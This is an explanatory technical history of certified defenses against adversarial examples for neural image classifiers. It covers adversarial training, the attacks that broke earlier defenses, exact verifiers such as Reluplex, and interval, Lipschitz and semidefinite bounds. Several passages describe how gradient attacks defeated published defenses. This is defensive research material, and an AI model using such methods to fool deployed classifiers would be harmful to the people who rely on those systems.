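# The near-simultaneous emergence of certified adversarial defenses in 2017–2018

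## What does a certified defense guarantee that an ordinary defense does not?

A certified defense protects a neural network against deliberately altered inputs and comes with a proof that, for a given input, no alteration up to a stated size can change the network's answer. The evidence for an ordinary defense is weaker, because it shows only that certain attacks have failed so far. Between October 2017 and mid-2018, groups at Stanford University, Carnegie Mellon University, ETH Zurich and the AI company DeepMind published ways of computing such proofs.

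The networks in question are classifiers. A classifier takes an input $x$ (here an image, as a list of pixel values), computes a score $f_k(x)$ for each class $k$, and answers with the class that scores highest. If the correct class is $y$, the *margin* over a rival class $j$ is

$$m_j(x) = f_y(x) - f_j(x),$$

and a single negative margin means a wrong answer. Between the pixels and the scores, the network alternates two kinds of step. A linear layer multiplies a vector by a matrix of weights and adds constants. An activation function then acts on each resulting number separately; the usual one in this literature is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes $\max(0, z)$ and so turns negative numbers into zero. Without the ReLUs the whole stack would collapse into one linear map, and the problem below would be easy.

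An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has changed slightly, on purpose, so that the classifier gets it wrong. "Slightly" needs a definition, and the one that most of this work uses allows every pixel to move independently by at most $\epsilon$, the perturbation radius. The allowed inputs form a box around $x$, which mathematicians call the $\ell_\infty$ ball:

$$B_\epsilon(x) = \{x' : |x'_i - x_i| \le \epsilon \text{ for every } i\}.$$

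Locus Lab (2019), a research group at Carnegie Mellon, demonstrates an attack on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes. It uses projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard strong attack of the period. PGD raises the loss, the number that training lowers and that is large when the network is wrong. It computes how the loss responds to each pixel, shifts every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, pulls back any pixel that has changed by more than the allowed radius, and repeats. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and a radius of 8/255, twenty steps reduced a network's accuracy from 95% to 0%, although the altered frog in the demonstration still looks like the same frog.

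### Two sides of the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the defender's task as one optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L(\theta, x', y)\Big].$$

Here $\theta$ is all the weights, $L$ is the loss, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause by changing an image in allowed ways, and the outer minimum is the trainer's search for weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average. If that loss were close to zero on an image, the network would be guaranteed to resist every allowed attack on it, because the maximum covers all of them.

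Nobody can compute the inner maximum in a reasonable time. As a function of the pixels, the loss of a deep network has many separate peaks, and PGD climbs whichever one is near its starting point. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on single images and found that the peaks had very similar heights, which they took as evidence that no attack using gradients would do much better. They conceded, however, that isolated, much higher peaks could exist. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) gives an example, a handwritten eight that a small network still classified correctly after 200 PGD steps from each of ten starting points. Exhaustive search of the same box found a version that the network classified as a two.

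An attack, then, returns one point in the box, and the loss at one point cannot exceed the maximum over all of them. It gives a lower bound. A *certificate* comes from the other side. It rests on a calculation that covers every point in the box at once, usually by replacing the true set of possible network outputs with a larger and simpler set that contains it. The worst value over the larger set is an upper bound:

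$$L(\text{attack}) \;\le\; \max_{x' \in B_\epsilon(x)} L \;\le\; L(\text{certified bound}).$$

Either bound can stand in for the maximum during training. Adversarial training, the method of Mądry and colleagues, minimises the lower bound. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) explain in *Certified Defenses Against Adversarial Examples* why this can fail. Suppose that under one setting of the weights the true worst-case loss on an image is 2.0, but the attack reaches only 0.3 because the loss surface around the image is jagged. Under another setting, the true worst case is 0.8 and the attack reaches 0.7. Training against the attack would favour the first setting, even though its true worst-case loss is much higher. In general, the optimiser tends to move towards weights for which the attack underestimates the worst-case loss. Raghunathan and colleagues point to defenses that had shrunk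 the gradient at the training images themselves. The loss surface curved sharply just beside those images, and stronger attacks found the high loss there.

An upper bound errs in the opposite direction, by overestimating the worst-case loss. Training on it can also mislead, because weights for which the bound is loose look worse than they are. The optimiser tends to avoid those weights and may miss a good network. The final bound is "safe" only in the sense that no later attack inside the box can produce a loss above it.

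### Counting errors

Researchers use two measures to bound a network's worst-case error on test images. *Attack error*, the lower bound, is the share of images that a particular attack gets the network to misclassify. *Certified error*, the upper bound, is the share that lack a certificate, which is a proof that every margin for the correct class stays positive throughout the box. For the network that Raghunathan and colleagues trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the attack error under PGD at radius 0.1 was 15% and the certified error was 35%. This means that 20% of the images had no certificate even though the attack failed on them.

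An exact verifier always either finds an adversarial example or proves that there is none. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) did this for an MNIST classifier at radius 0.1, finding adversarial examples for 4.38% of the test images and certifying all the others. But the computing time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so most certified defenses of 2017 and 2018 gave up exactness. In the terminology of *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2020), these defenses use methods that are *sound* (any property they confirm does hold) but not *complete* (they may fail to confirm a property that holds).

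Locus Lab illustrated incompleteness by training a small network to separate twelve points in the plane, then trying to certify each point against every move within a small square. Eight points passed. For three of the other four, the square crossed the boundary between the classes, so no sound method could have certified them. The last square lay entirely on the correct side, but certification failed because the simplified set was too large.

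On a toy problem, the relaxation loses one point in twelve. Locus Lab reports that the same relaxation is far too loose to be useful on ordinary networks trained on real data, which is why the difference between *verification* and *certified training* matters. Verification computes certificates for a network that is already trained. Certified training includes the upper bound in the loss, so the weights adapt to make the bound small. The resulting network is both more robust and easier to prove things about, and it can be hard to tell how much each effect contributes to an improvement in certified error.

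On MNIST at radius 0.1, an adversarially trained network from Gowal and colleagues had an attack error of 1.34%, but their verifier could not establish a useful certified error for it within the time limit. A network they trained on an upper bound had a higher attack error, 2.11%, and a certified error of 2.23%. The first network may well be more robust, but only the second has a useful proven limit on its error. Undiscovered attacks at that radius could raise the second network's error by at most 0.12 percentage points.

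The proof covers only one input and the box of inputs within a given radius of it, and a rotated copy of an image will usually lie outside that box. The proof does not require a label, however. Wong and Kolter (2018), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, point out that a user can run the same calculation on an input of unknown class to check whether the network's answer is constant throughout the box. If it is, the input cannot be an adversarial example made within that radius, although the answer may still be wrong for ordinary reasons. If the calculation cannot prove that the answer is constant, the system flags the input, and some of the flagged inputs will be harmless.

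### The linear case

For a classifier with no hidden layers, all of this can be done exactly with pencil and paper. Let each score be a weighted sum of the pixels, $f_k(x) = w_k \cdot x$, and write $d = w_y - w_j$ for the difference between the weights of the correct class and those of the rival. Moving from $x$ to $x'$ changes the margin by $\sum_i d_i (x'_i - x_i)$. No pixel can move by more than $\epsilon$, so no term in the sum can fall below $-\epsilon |d_i|$, and therefore

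$$m_j(x') \;\ge\; m_j(x) - \epsilon \sum_i |d_i| \;=\; m_j(x) - \epsilon \|d\|_1 .$$

The quantity $\|d\|_1$, the sum of the absolute values, is the $\ell_1$ norm of the weight difference. The bound is tight: an attacker who lowers every pixel with positive $d_i$ by $\epsilon$, and raises every pixel with negative $d_i$ by $\epsilon$, reduces the margin by exactly this amount. (Pixels that are already fully black or white cannot move outwards, so on real images the drop may be somewhat smaller.)

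The formula also shows why invisible changes to an image can shift the margin so much. An MNIST image has 784 pixels. If the weight differences average 0.05 in absolute value and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, changing one pixel can shift the margin by only about 0.005, but changing all of them can shift it by 3.92.

With two classes, the loss depends only on the margin and rises as the margin falls. The inner maximum is therefore the ordinary loss evaluated at the reduced margin, and the min-max problem becomes a plain minimisation with an $\ell_1$ penalty inside the loss. Wong and Kolter credit this observation to early work on adversarial examples. The lower and upper bounds coincide, so a certified defense adds nothing in this case, and the difficulties arise only when the ReLU is introduced.

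### Intervals through a deep network

The simplest certificate for a deep network keeps track of a range for each number inside it. This is *interval propagation*, and Gowal and colleagues give it in a convenient form. Describe the box entering a linear layer by its centre $\mu$ and its radius $r$ in each coordinate. If the layer has weights $W$ and constants $b$, the box coming out has

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r,$$

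where $|W|$ is the matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. At the first layer $r$ is $\epsilon$ in every coordinate, and the second formula is the linear bound again, one unit at a time. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends: a range $[l, u]$ becomes $[\max(0,l), \max(0,u)]$. Repeat to the last layer, take the lowest value that the ranges allow for each margin, and if all of these are positive the input has its certificate. The whole calculation costs about as much as running the network twice.

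A small example shows both the method and its weakness. The input has two coordinates, $x = (0.5, 0.4)$, and $\epsilon = 0.1$. The first layer computes $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$. The centres are 0.1 and 0.9 and both radii are 0.2, which gives the ranges $[-0.1, 0.3]$ and $[0.7, 1.1]$. The ReLUs turn these into $[0, 0.3]$ and $[0.7, 1.1]$. The margin is the second hidden value minus the first, minus 0.5. On the unaltered input it is $0.9 - 0.1 - 0.5 = 0.3$. The interval bound uses the bottom of the second range and the top of the first, which gives $0.7 - 0.3 - 0.5 = -0.1$, so the certificate fails.

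Yet the input is safe, since the true minimum of the margin over the box is 0.1. The first hidden value reaches 0.3 only when $x_1$ is 0.6, and the second falls to 0.7 only when $x_1$ is 0.4. No input does both, but the ranges do not reflect that the two hidden values depend on the same pixels.

This loss grows with depth. In *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023) isolate the effect by studying networks without ReLUs, where the exact output ranges are easy to compute. The width of the exact range comes from multiplying all the weight matrices together and then taking absolute values, so positive and negative contributions cancel. Interval propagation prevents this cancellation by taking absolute values at every layer before multiplying. For two layers of random weights with 500 units between them, the exact range is on average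 about 0.056 times as wide as the interval range. The ratio shrinks exponentially with the number of layers. With four layers at least that wide throughout, the interval range is more than 300 times too wide. Experiments with ReLU networks showed the same decline.

These figures describe networks before training. When Gowal and colleagues trained on the interval bound itself, the weights adapted until the bound was nearly tight. On MNIST at radius 0.3, intervals alone gave a certified error of 8.21%, compared with 8.05% from a solver that needs far more computation. The adaptation lowers ordinary accuracy. When Mao and colleagues tested networks of the same design on CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, the adversarially trained network classified 81.2% of unaltered images correctly, while the interval-trained network classified 63.0% correctly.

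A tighter bound can come from *weak duality*. Every constrained maximisation problem has a dual, which is a companion problem over a new set of variables. Any permitted choice of those variables gives a value at or above the true maximum, so a program can stop at any such choice and still have a valid certificate. A better choice gives a tighter certificate.

Raghunathan and colleagues at Stanford derived their bound from a semidefinite program, a convex optimisation over matrices, and used it to train networks with one hidden layer. Wong and Kolter at Carnegie Mellon used the dual of a linear program and trained deeper networks. Mirman, Gehr and Vechev (2018) at ETH Zurich used a technique from program analysis for training in *Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks*. DeepMind's first paper, *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* by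 Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), verified networks and left training to future work. *Training verified learners with learned verifiers* (2018) then addressed training.

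## Why did researchers want guarantees by mid-2017, and what stood in the way?

By mid-2017, researchers had seen a series of published defenses fail, each to an attack its inventors had not tried. The best-known example is *defensive distillation*, which Nicolas Papernot and colleagues presented at a security conference in 2016. The method trains one network in the usual way, then trains a second to reproduce the first one's class probabilities instead of the bare labels. The second network gave existing attacks little gradient to follow. In July 2016, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner of the University of California, Berkeley, replied that distillation did not make networks robust, and in August they published a stronger attack that worked on networks in general.

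PGD looks for the highest loss inside a fixed box. The Carlini–Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that turns the network's answer into a chosen class $t$. As Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, set it out, the attacker minimises

$$d(x, x') + c \cdot \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} f_i(x') - f_t(x'),\; 0\Big),$$

where $d$ measures the size of the change and $c$ is a weight. The second term falls to zero once class $t$ has the top score. The formula uses the raw scores, before the network converts them into probabilities, and it was in that conversion that distillation had flattened the gradient.

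Some researchers then gave up on classifying altered images correctly and tried to detect them instead. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (May 2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection schemes from seven papers published in the previous year. Many missed adversarial examples even when the attacker knew nothing about the detector. All ten failed when the attacker knew about the detector and chose a loss function suited to it.

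Weak testing could also produce impossible accuracy figures. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy at a perturbation radius of 0.7, with pixel values from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change every pixel by 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could truly be that accurate at that radius. The earlier paper's only test was an attack that takes a single step along the gradient.

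### A defense that held up without a proof

Adversarial training did better. Mądry and colleagues published their version in June 2017, training on images produced by PGD rather than by a single-step attack. Their MNIST network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly, and 89.3% under their strongest attack at radius 0.3. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, and 45.8% under their strongest attack at radius 8 on the 0–255 pixel scale. Networks needed extra capacity to achieve this, and small ones trained against PGD gave the same answer for every image.

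The MNIST results also show why such figures are provisional. With one starting point, accuracy was 93.2% against 40 PGD steps and 91.8% against 100. With 20 starting points, it was 90.4% against 40 steps from each and 89.3% against 100. Accuracy fell slightly with each increase in the attacker's effort, and no number of steps can prove that a stronger attack wouldn't find more errors.

Mądry and colleagues expected little further decline, because they believed PGD was close to the best any gradient attack could do. They also released their networks and invited others to attack them. They compared defending against gradient attacks to cryptography, which protects messages only against attackers with limited computing power. But cryptographers define precisely what a limited attacker can do, and "an attack that uses gradients" is a much looser category. In mid-2017 nobody could rule out that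 a stronger attack would break adversarial training, as one had broken distillation.

In February 2018, *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) reported the largest test of defenses in this period. It examined nine papers accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. All nine claimed robustness against attackers with full knowledge of the network, but none offered a proof. (The study left out two accepted papers with provable claims, including the one by Raghunathan and colleagues at Stanford.) Seven of the nine relied on *obfuscated gradients*, meaning that the design of the defense made the gradient useless to an attacker, although adversarial examples still existed. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

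| Defense | What it does | Test images | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | turns each pixel into a string of ones and zeros | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | crops, compresses or rebuilds the image | ImageNet | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | flags images by their distances to neighbours | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | switches off hidden units at random | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
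| Random resizing and padding | changes the image's size and position at random | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | moves the image towards a more probable one | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | replaces the image with a generated lookalike | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training | trains on PGD images | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | adds attack images made on another network | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

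The data sets and radii differ between rows, so the rows are not a ranking. Only the last two defenses did not obfuscate gradients, and the study's attacks could not reduce either one's accuracy below the level its inventors had claimed.

A gradient can become useless in several ways. Athalye and colleagues call it shattered when it is missing or wrong, as happens with thermometer encoding. This encoding writes a pixel value of 0.66 as 1111110000, and a tiny change in the pixel usually changes none of the ten digits, so the gradient is zero. The attackers ran the real encoding forwards but replaced each abrupt step with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient, and this approximation was good enough. The inventors had combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The new attack reduced this to 30%, which is lower than adversarial training achieves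 alone.

When a defense is random, the gradient for one draw is a poor guide to the gradient for the next, so the attackers averaged over many draws. The researchers who proposed random resizing had dismissed such an attack as "computationally impossible", but it reduced their defense's accuracy from 32.8% to zero. Other defenses run a long optimisation on each image before classifying it. This makes them act like extremely deep networks, whose gradients shrink to nothing or explode, so the attackers again substituted a simpler calculation.

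Athalye and colleagues list warning signs of a bad evaluation. One is that random guessing finds adversarial examples where PGD finds none. Another is that an attack with no limit on its radius still fails on some images, which should be impossible. Checking for these signs can expose a bad evaluation, but passing the checks does not prove that every attack will fail, and a single successful attack is enough to break a defense.

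The study appeared several months after the first certified defenses, so it cannot have prompted them, but it gives a fair picture of how well the alternatives worked at the time.

### Exact proofs, one input at a time

Engineers who wanted to use neural networks in aircraft and cars had a separate reason to ask for proofs, because regulators expect evidence that covers every situation within a stated range. Tests on samples cannot provide that evidence. A small field of neural-network verification was developing to meet this need, using exact verifiers.

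The most influential was *Reluplex*, which Katz, Barrett and colleagues published in February 2017. It extends the simplex algorithm, the classic method for solving systems of linear inequalities. Only the ReLUs keep a network from being linear, and each ReLU either outputs zero or passes its input on unchanged. Once every ReLU is fixed in one of these two modes, the whole question becomes a linear one that simplex can answer. But a network with 300 ReLUs has $2^{300}$ combinations of modes, or about $10^{90}$, which is far too many to check one by one.

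Reluplex avoids most of these. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and temporarily allows values that don't satisfy the ReLU function. It then repairs these violations one at a time, as simplex repairs violated inequalities. The program splits the problem into two cases, one per mode, only when the same ReLU has needed repair five times. It also tightens the range of each variable as it runs, which often determines the modes of more ReLUs without any split. Katz and colleagues frequently found that splitting on a tenth of the ReLUs was enough to determine the modes of all the others.

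They tested Reluplex on 45 networks built for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network had 300 ReLUs and five inputs, such as the distance and angle to the other aircraft. Of eight simple queries, a leading commercial solver answered three within four hours, and two well-known logic solvers answered none. Reluplex answered all eight, the slowest in 93 seconds. It also found an input on which one network contradicted the lookup table that the networks were meant to replace.

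Harder questions took far longer. Checking one safety property took 180,288 seconds, or just over 50 hours, and the check of another timed out. When Katz and colleagues tested whether a network's advice stayed constant in a box around a given input, the time depended heavily on the size of the box, because a wider box leaves more ReLUs undecided. For one input, a radius of 0.01 took six seconds and a radius of 0.1 took four hours.

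Better programming can speed this up, but there is a theoretical obstacle too. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying a ReLU network is NP-complete, by showing that a network can encode 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each satisfied if at least one of three true-or-false terms is true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

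$$y = 1 - \max(0,\; 1 - q_1 - q_2 - q_3).$$

This gives 1 if any of the three terms is 1, and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for $n$ clauses, so it can output $n$ only if some input satisfies the whole formula. A few more ReLUs keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. A verifier that was fast on every network would therefore solve 3-SAT fast, and no known algorithm solves 3-SAT in polynomial time.

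Other exact methods arrived within months. *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) described a tool named Planet, which searches over the modes of the units and uses a linear approximation of the network to rule out combinations early. Carnegie Mellon's method later used the same approximation of the ReLU. Ehlers's image test used a small MNIST network and a single handwritten 3. Planet proved in 1 minute 47 seconds that changing each pixel by at most 8%, with the border left alone, could not make the network classify the 3 as a 4. At 12%, Planet had not finished when it reached Ehlers's four-hour time limit.

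A further approach hands the problem to a general-purpose optimiser. Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess (2017), in *Maximum Resilience of Artificial Neural Networks*, and Lomuscio and Maganti (2017), in *An approach to reachability analysis for feed-forward ReLU neural networks*, both wrote the network as a *mixed-integer program*, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For a ReLU with input $z$ and output $a$, take a variable $b$ that can only be 0 or 1 and a constant $M$ at least as large as $|z|$ can get. The constraints are

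$$a \ge 0, \qquad a \ge z, \qquad a \le z + (1-b)M, \qquad a \le bM.$$

If $b = 1$, the constraints force $a = z$, and if $b = 0$, they force $a = 0$. The optimiser runs much faster when $M$ is small, so Cheng and colleagues first used interval propagation to find the range of each $z$. They also dropped $b$ wherever that range did not cross zero. With these and other refinements, the solver ran about a hundred times faster than on the plain encoding. The encoding still needed a binary variable for every ReLU whose range crossed zero.

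None of these tools could have worked inside a training loop. If queries typically took as long as Ehlers's successful one, which is a generous assumption, checking one image against nine rival classes would take 16 minutes on his laptop processor. One pass through the 60,000 MNIST training images would take almost two years. Training needs many passes, and the weights change at every step, so proofs about the earlier weights would no longer apply.

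The main obstacle to training with exact solvers was their running time, more than the lack of a gradient. Training requires the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the weights. Danskin's theorem, which Mądry and colleagues use to justify adversarial training, implies that for smooth functions this gradient can be computed at the worst input. An exact solver that returned the worst input would therefore have been useful for training if it had run in milliseconds.

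Exact verification later improved, as Tjeng and colleagues showed on MNIST, but part of that progress was on networks from the groups that had developed certified training. Tjeng and colleagues thank Eric Wong of Carnegie Mellon and Aditi Raghunathan of Stanford, among others, for supplying networks to verify. Researchers are also still extending the older tools. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts Reluplex to convolutional networks, the usual design for images.

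### Ten digits and 72 hidden units

In September 2017, Carlini, who had broken many defenses, joined Guy Katz, Clark Barrett and David Dill, three of the creators of Reluplex, to measure a defense's robustness precisely. For each image and each wrong class, they looked for the smallest change that would produce that class, rather than testing whether an attack succeeded at a fixed radius. They started from a Carlini–Wagner adversarial example, used Reluplex to check whether a closer one existed, and halved the remaining range until they knew the minimum distance to within 0.001.

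The network had to be tiny, with three layers of 24 hidden units, and it classified 97% of MNIST digits correctly. The team paired each of ten images with its nine wrong classes, giving 90 searches, and ran them on an ordinary version of the network and an adversarially trained version. With distance measured by the largest change to any pixel, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches on the ordinary network and 81 on the adversarially trained one.

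For the 35 searches that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the average minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. This was the first proof that a defense designed without a guarantee had worked, though it covers only those images on that network. The 35 were probably not typical, because searches on the ordinary network tended to finish when the distance was short. The factor is about 3.3 if all 90 searches are counted, using the closest example found where Reluplex ran out of time. In seven of the 35 cases, adversarial training reduced the minimum distance, by 13% on average.

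The study also found that the Carlini–Wagner adversarial examples were on average only about 12% further from the original image than the closest possible ones, though for many images the gap was 30% or 40%. Strong attacks therefore gave a decent estimate of average robustness, at least on a network this small, but could be badly wrong about a particular image.

Carlini and colleagues were surprised to find that the adversarially trained network was much easier to verify. They had expected it to be harder because the searches began with larger distances. They guessed that fewer of its ReLUs changed mode between the original image and the adversarial one, but when they counted, they found no significant difference. The two networks were the same size and differed only in their training, so training had greatly affected how easily a program could prove things about them.

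### Cheap bounds from slopes

Another kind of guarantee requires much less computation and limits how steep the network can be. The *Lipschitz constant* of a function is the largest ratio of a change in its output to the change in its input that caused it. If a margin has Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$, no perturbation of size $\epsilon$ can lower it by more than $\Lambda\epsilon$. For a chain of layers, the product of the layers' constants is an upper bound on $\Lambda$. A ReLU has a constant of 1. When size means the largest change in any coordinate, the constant of a linear layer is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row of its weight matrix.

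The first layer of the small network in the previous section computes $x_1 - x_2$ and $x_1 + x_2$. Both rows have an absolute sum of 2, and so does the final step, which subtracts one hidden value from the other. The product is 4, so by this bound a perturbation of radius 0.1 could lower the margin of 0.3 by as much as 0.4, to $-0.1$. Intervals give the same bound, while the true minimum is $+0.1$. In larger networks the product usually gives a looser bound than intervals, because it applies the largest absolute row sum in each layer to every unit in that layer and treats ReLUs as active even when they are off throughout the box.

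The product also grows exponentially with depth. Ten layers with a constant of 2 each give 1,024. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, dealt with this by training each layer to have a constant of about 1. They measured perturbations by their Euclidean length, the $\ell_2$ norm, for which the constant of a weight matrix is its largest singular value (the most that it can stretch any vector). After each ordinary training step they applied a correction,

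$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W - \beta\, W W^{\top} W,$$

with a small $\beta$. The correction changes each singular value $s$ to $(1+\beta)s - \beta s^3$, which raises values below 1 and lowers those slightly above it. This is cheap enough for large networks, and the networks kept their accuracy on ordinary images while resisting attacks better than normally trained ones.

But Cisse and colleagues used the Lipschitz constant to guide training and then tested the resulting networks with attacks. The constant has a basic weakness as a certificate because one number has to hold for the entire space of inputs. A good classifier is nearly flat around each image and changes steeply at the boundaries between classes. The steep parts determine the constant, which then applies even to images far from them.

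### The closest forerunner

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), at Saarland University, used the slope near the image instead in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, posted in May 2017. They considered guarantees "absolutely necessary when a classifier becomes part of a safety-critical technical system", and wanted authors to report them routinely next to accuracy. They presented theirs as the first for individual inputs. Reluplex had proved robustness around particular inputs three months earlier, but it relied on a search, while the new guarantee came from a formula.

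The argument needs only basic calculus. Along the straight line from $x$ to $x + \delta$, the margin changes by the slope added up over the distance. It can therefore fall by at most the length of $\delta$ times the steepest slope on the way. Let $m_j$ now be the margin of the predicted class $c$ over class $j$, and let $G_j(R)$ be its steepest slope within distance $R$ of $x$:

$$G_j(R) = \max_{\|x' - x\|_p \le R} \|\nabla m_j(x')\|_q.$$

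Whatever $R$ one chooses, the network's answer cannot change as long as

$$\|\delta\|_p \;<\; \min\Big(R,\; \min_{j \ne c} \frac{m_j(x)}{G_j(R)}\Big).$$

Here $p$ is the norm that measures the perturbation, and $q$ is the matching norm for slopes, with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. The formula uses the steepest slope within radius $R$, and the guarantee cannot exceed $R$. Suppose the margin is 2. If the slope stays below 4 within $R = 0.5$, the guarantee is 0.5. If slopes reach 8 within $R = 1$, the guarantee shrinks to 0.25. A simple search finds the best $R$. For a linear classifier the slope is constant, so the formula is exact.

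For a neural network, the hard part is finding $G_j(R)$. Hein and Andriushchenko bounded it for the $\ell_2$ norm and one hidden layer, with a smoothed version of the ReLU whose slope $\sigma'$ rises steadily from 0 to 1. Let $u_r$ be the input weights of hidden unit $r$. Within distance $R$ of $x$, the unit's input stays between $u_r \cdot x - R\|u_r\|_2$ and $u_r \cdot x + R\|u_r\|_2$, so $\sigma'$ stays between its values at these two ends, $\sigma'^-_r$ and $\sigma'^+_r$. The squared slope of the margin is a sum over pairs of hidden units, and each pair has a fixed coefficient

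$$\beta_{rm} = (w_{jr} - w_{cr})(w_{jm} - w_{cm})\; u_r \cdot u_m,$$

where $w_{jr}$ is the weight from unit $r$ to the score of class $j$. Taking the highest slopes where the coefficient is positive and the lowest where it is negative gives

$$G_j(R)^2 \;\le\; \sum_{r,m} \Big[\max(\beta_{rm},0)\,\sigma'^+_r\sigma'^+_m + \min(\beta_{rm},0)\,\sigma'^-_r\sigma'^-_m\Big].$$

The bound is loose because it allows each pair of units a different worst-case input, even though all the units receive the same image. It still gave larger guarantees than a global constant. In networks with a single hidden layer of 1,024 units, guarantees from the global constant were on average 0.13 to 0.69 times as large as those from the local bound, depending on the data set and training method. The gap would widen in deeper networks.

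Hein and Andriushchenko also trained networks to be more robust, and here they came close to certified training without reaching it. They added a penalty to the loss:

$$\Omega = \operatorname*{mean}_{i,\,j,\,k}\; \big\|\nabla (f_j - f_k)(x_i)\big\|_2^2,$$

where the mean runs over all training images $x_i$ and all pairs of classes $j$ and $k$. This measures the slopes at the training images themselves. The guarantee depends on the steepest slope anywhere in a ball around an image, so a lower penalty did not ensure a better guarantee. They called the penalty a proxy for the bound. The bound itself has a gradient with respect to the weights, and in principle they could have trained on it. But it sums over about a million pairs of hidden units for every pair of classes, which is probably why they chose something cheaper.

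On MNIST, the proxy improved the guarantees with little or no loss of accuracy, but on CIFAR-10 the guarantees were not clearly better than with standard methods. The guarantees also covered only small $\ell_\infty$ boxes. In an image with 784 pixels, changing every pixel by $\epsilon$ gives an $\ell_2$ distance of $28\epsilon$. For one digit shown in the paper, an attack at an $\ell_2$ distance of 2.6 fooled the network trained with the penalty. Any valid $\ell_2$ guarantee for that digit had to be smaller than 2.6, so it could cover a box of radius 0.093 at most.

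Hein and Andriushchenko had no usable bound for networks with more layers, because their method would have to follow almost every path through the network separately, and the amount of computation rises rapidly with depth. When they trained a 32-layer network with the penalty, fooling it took perturbations two to three times as large, but they could measure this only with attacks. They called tight guarantees for deep networks a major open problem.

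Certified training needed an upper bound on the worst-case loss that a computer could evaluate for every image at every training step, and that an optimiser could lower by following its gradient. Exact verifiers already used one candidate, interval propagation. Ehlers and Cheng et al. both ran it to narrow the ranges before starting the slow exact search. It took little compute, had a gradient almost everywhere, and worked at any depth. But its bounds were very loose on the ordinary networks being verified, and neither paper tried training a network to make them tight.

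## How did Stanford's semidefinite bound work?

Aditi Raghunathan, Jacob Steinhardt and Percy Liang at Stanford bounded how steep the network is, where interval propagation bounds the range of each unit. Their starting inequality has the same form as Hein and Andriushchenko's, applied to the $\ell_\infty$ box. If every pixel can move by $\epsilon$, the margin can fall by at most $\epsilon$ times the sum of the absolute slopes, taken at the point of the box where that sum is largest:

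$$m_j(x') \;\ge\; m_j(x) - \epsilon \max_{\tilde x \in B_\epsilon(x)} \|\nabla m_j(\tilde x)\|_1 .$$

For a linear classifier, the slope is the same everywhere, so the bound reduces to the exact formula given earlier. With a hidden layer, the slope changes each time a ReLU turns on or off, so the hard part is bounding its largest value.

### From slopes to switches

Take a network with $n$ pixels and one hidden layer of $h$ units. Let $W$ be the weights into the hidden layer, and let $v$ be the output weights of the correct class minus those of the rival $j$. The slope of the margin with respect to pixel $i$ is

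$$\frac{\partial m_j}{\partial x_i} = \sum_r W_{ri}\, v_r\, s_r ,$$

where $s_r$ is 1 if hidden unit $r$ is on and 0 if it is off.

Which combinations of switches can occur inside the box depends on the image and on $\epsilon$. The Stanford group set that question aside and let every $s_r$ take any value from 0 to 1, independently of the others. This enlarges the set of candidates, so the maximum can only go up and the bound stays valid. They also rewrote the sum of absolute values as a maximum, since $\sum_i |a_i|$ is the largest value of $\sum_i t_i a_i$ when each $t_i$ lies between $-1$ and 1. The steepest possible slope is then at most

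$$Q_j = \max_{s \in [0,1]^h,\; t \in [-1,1]^n} \; \sum_{i,r} t_i\, W_{ri}\, v_r\, s_r ,$$

and an image has its certificate if $m_j(x) > \epsilon\, Q_j$ for every rival $j$.

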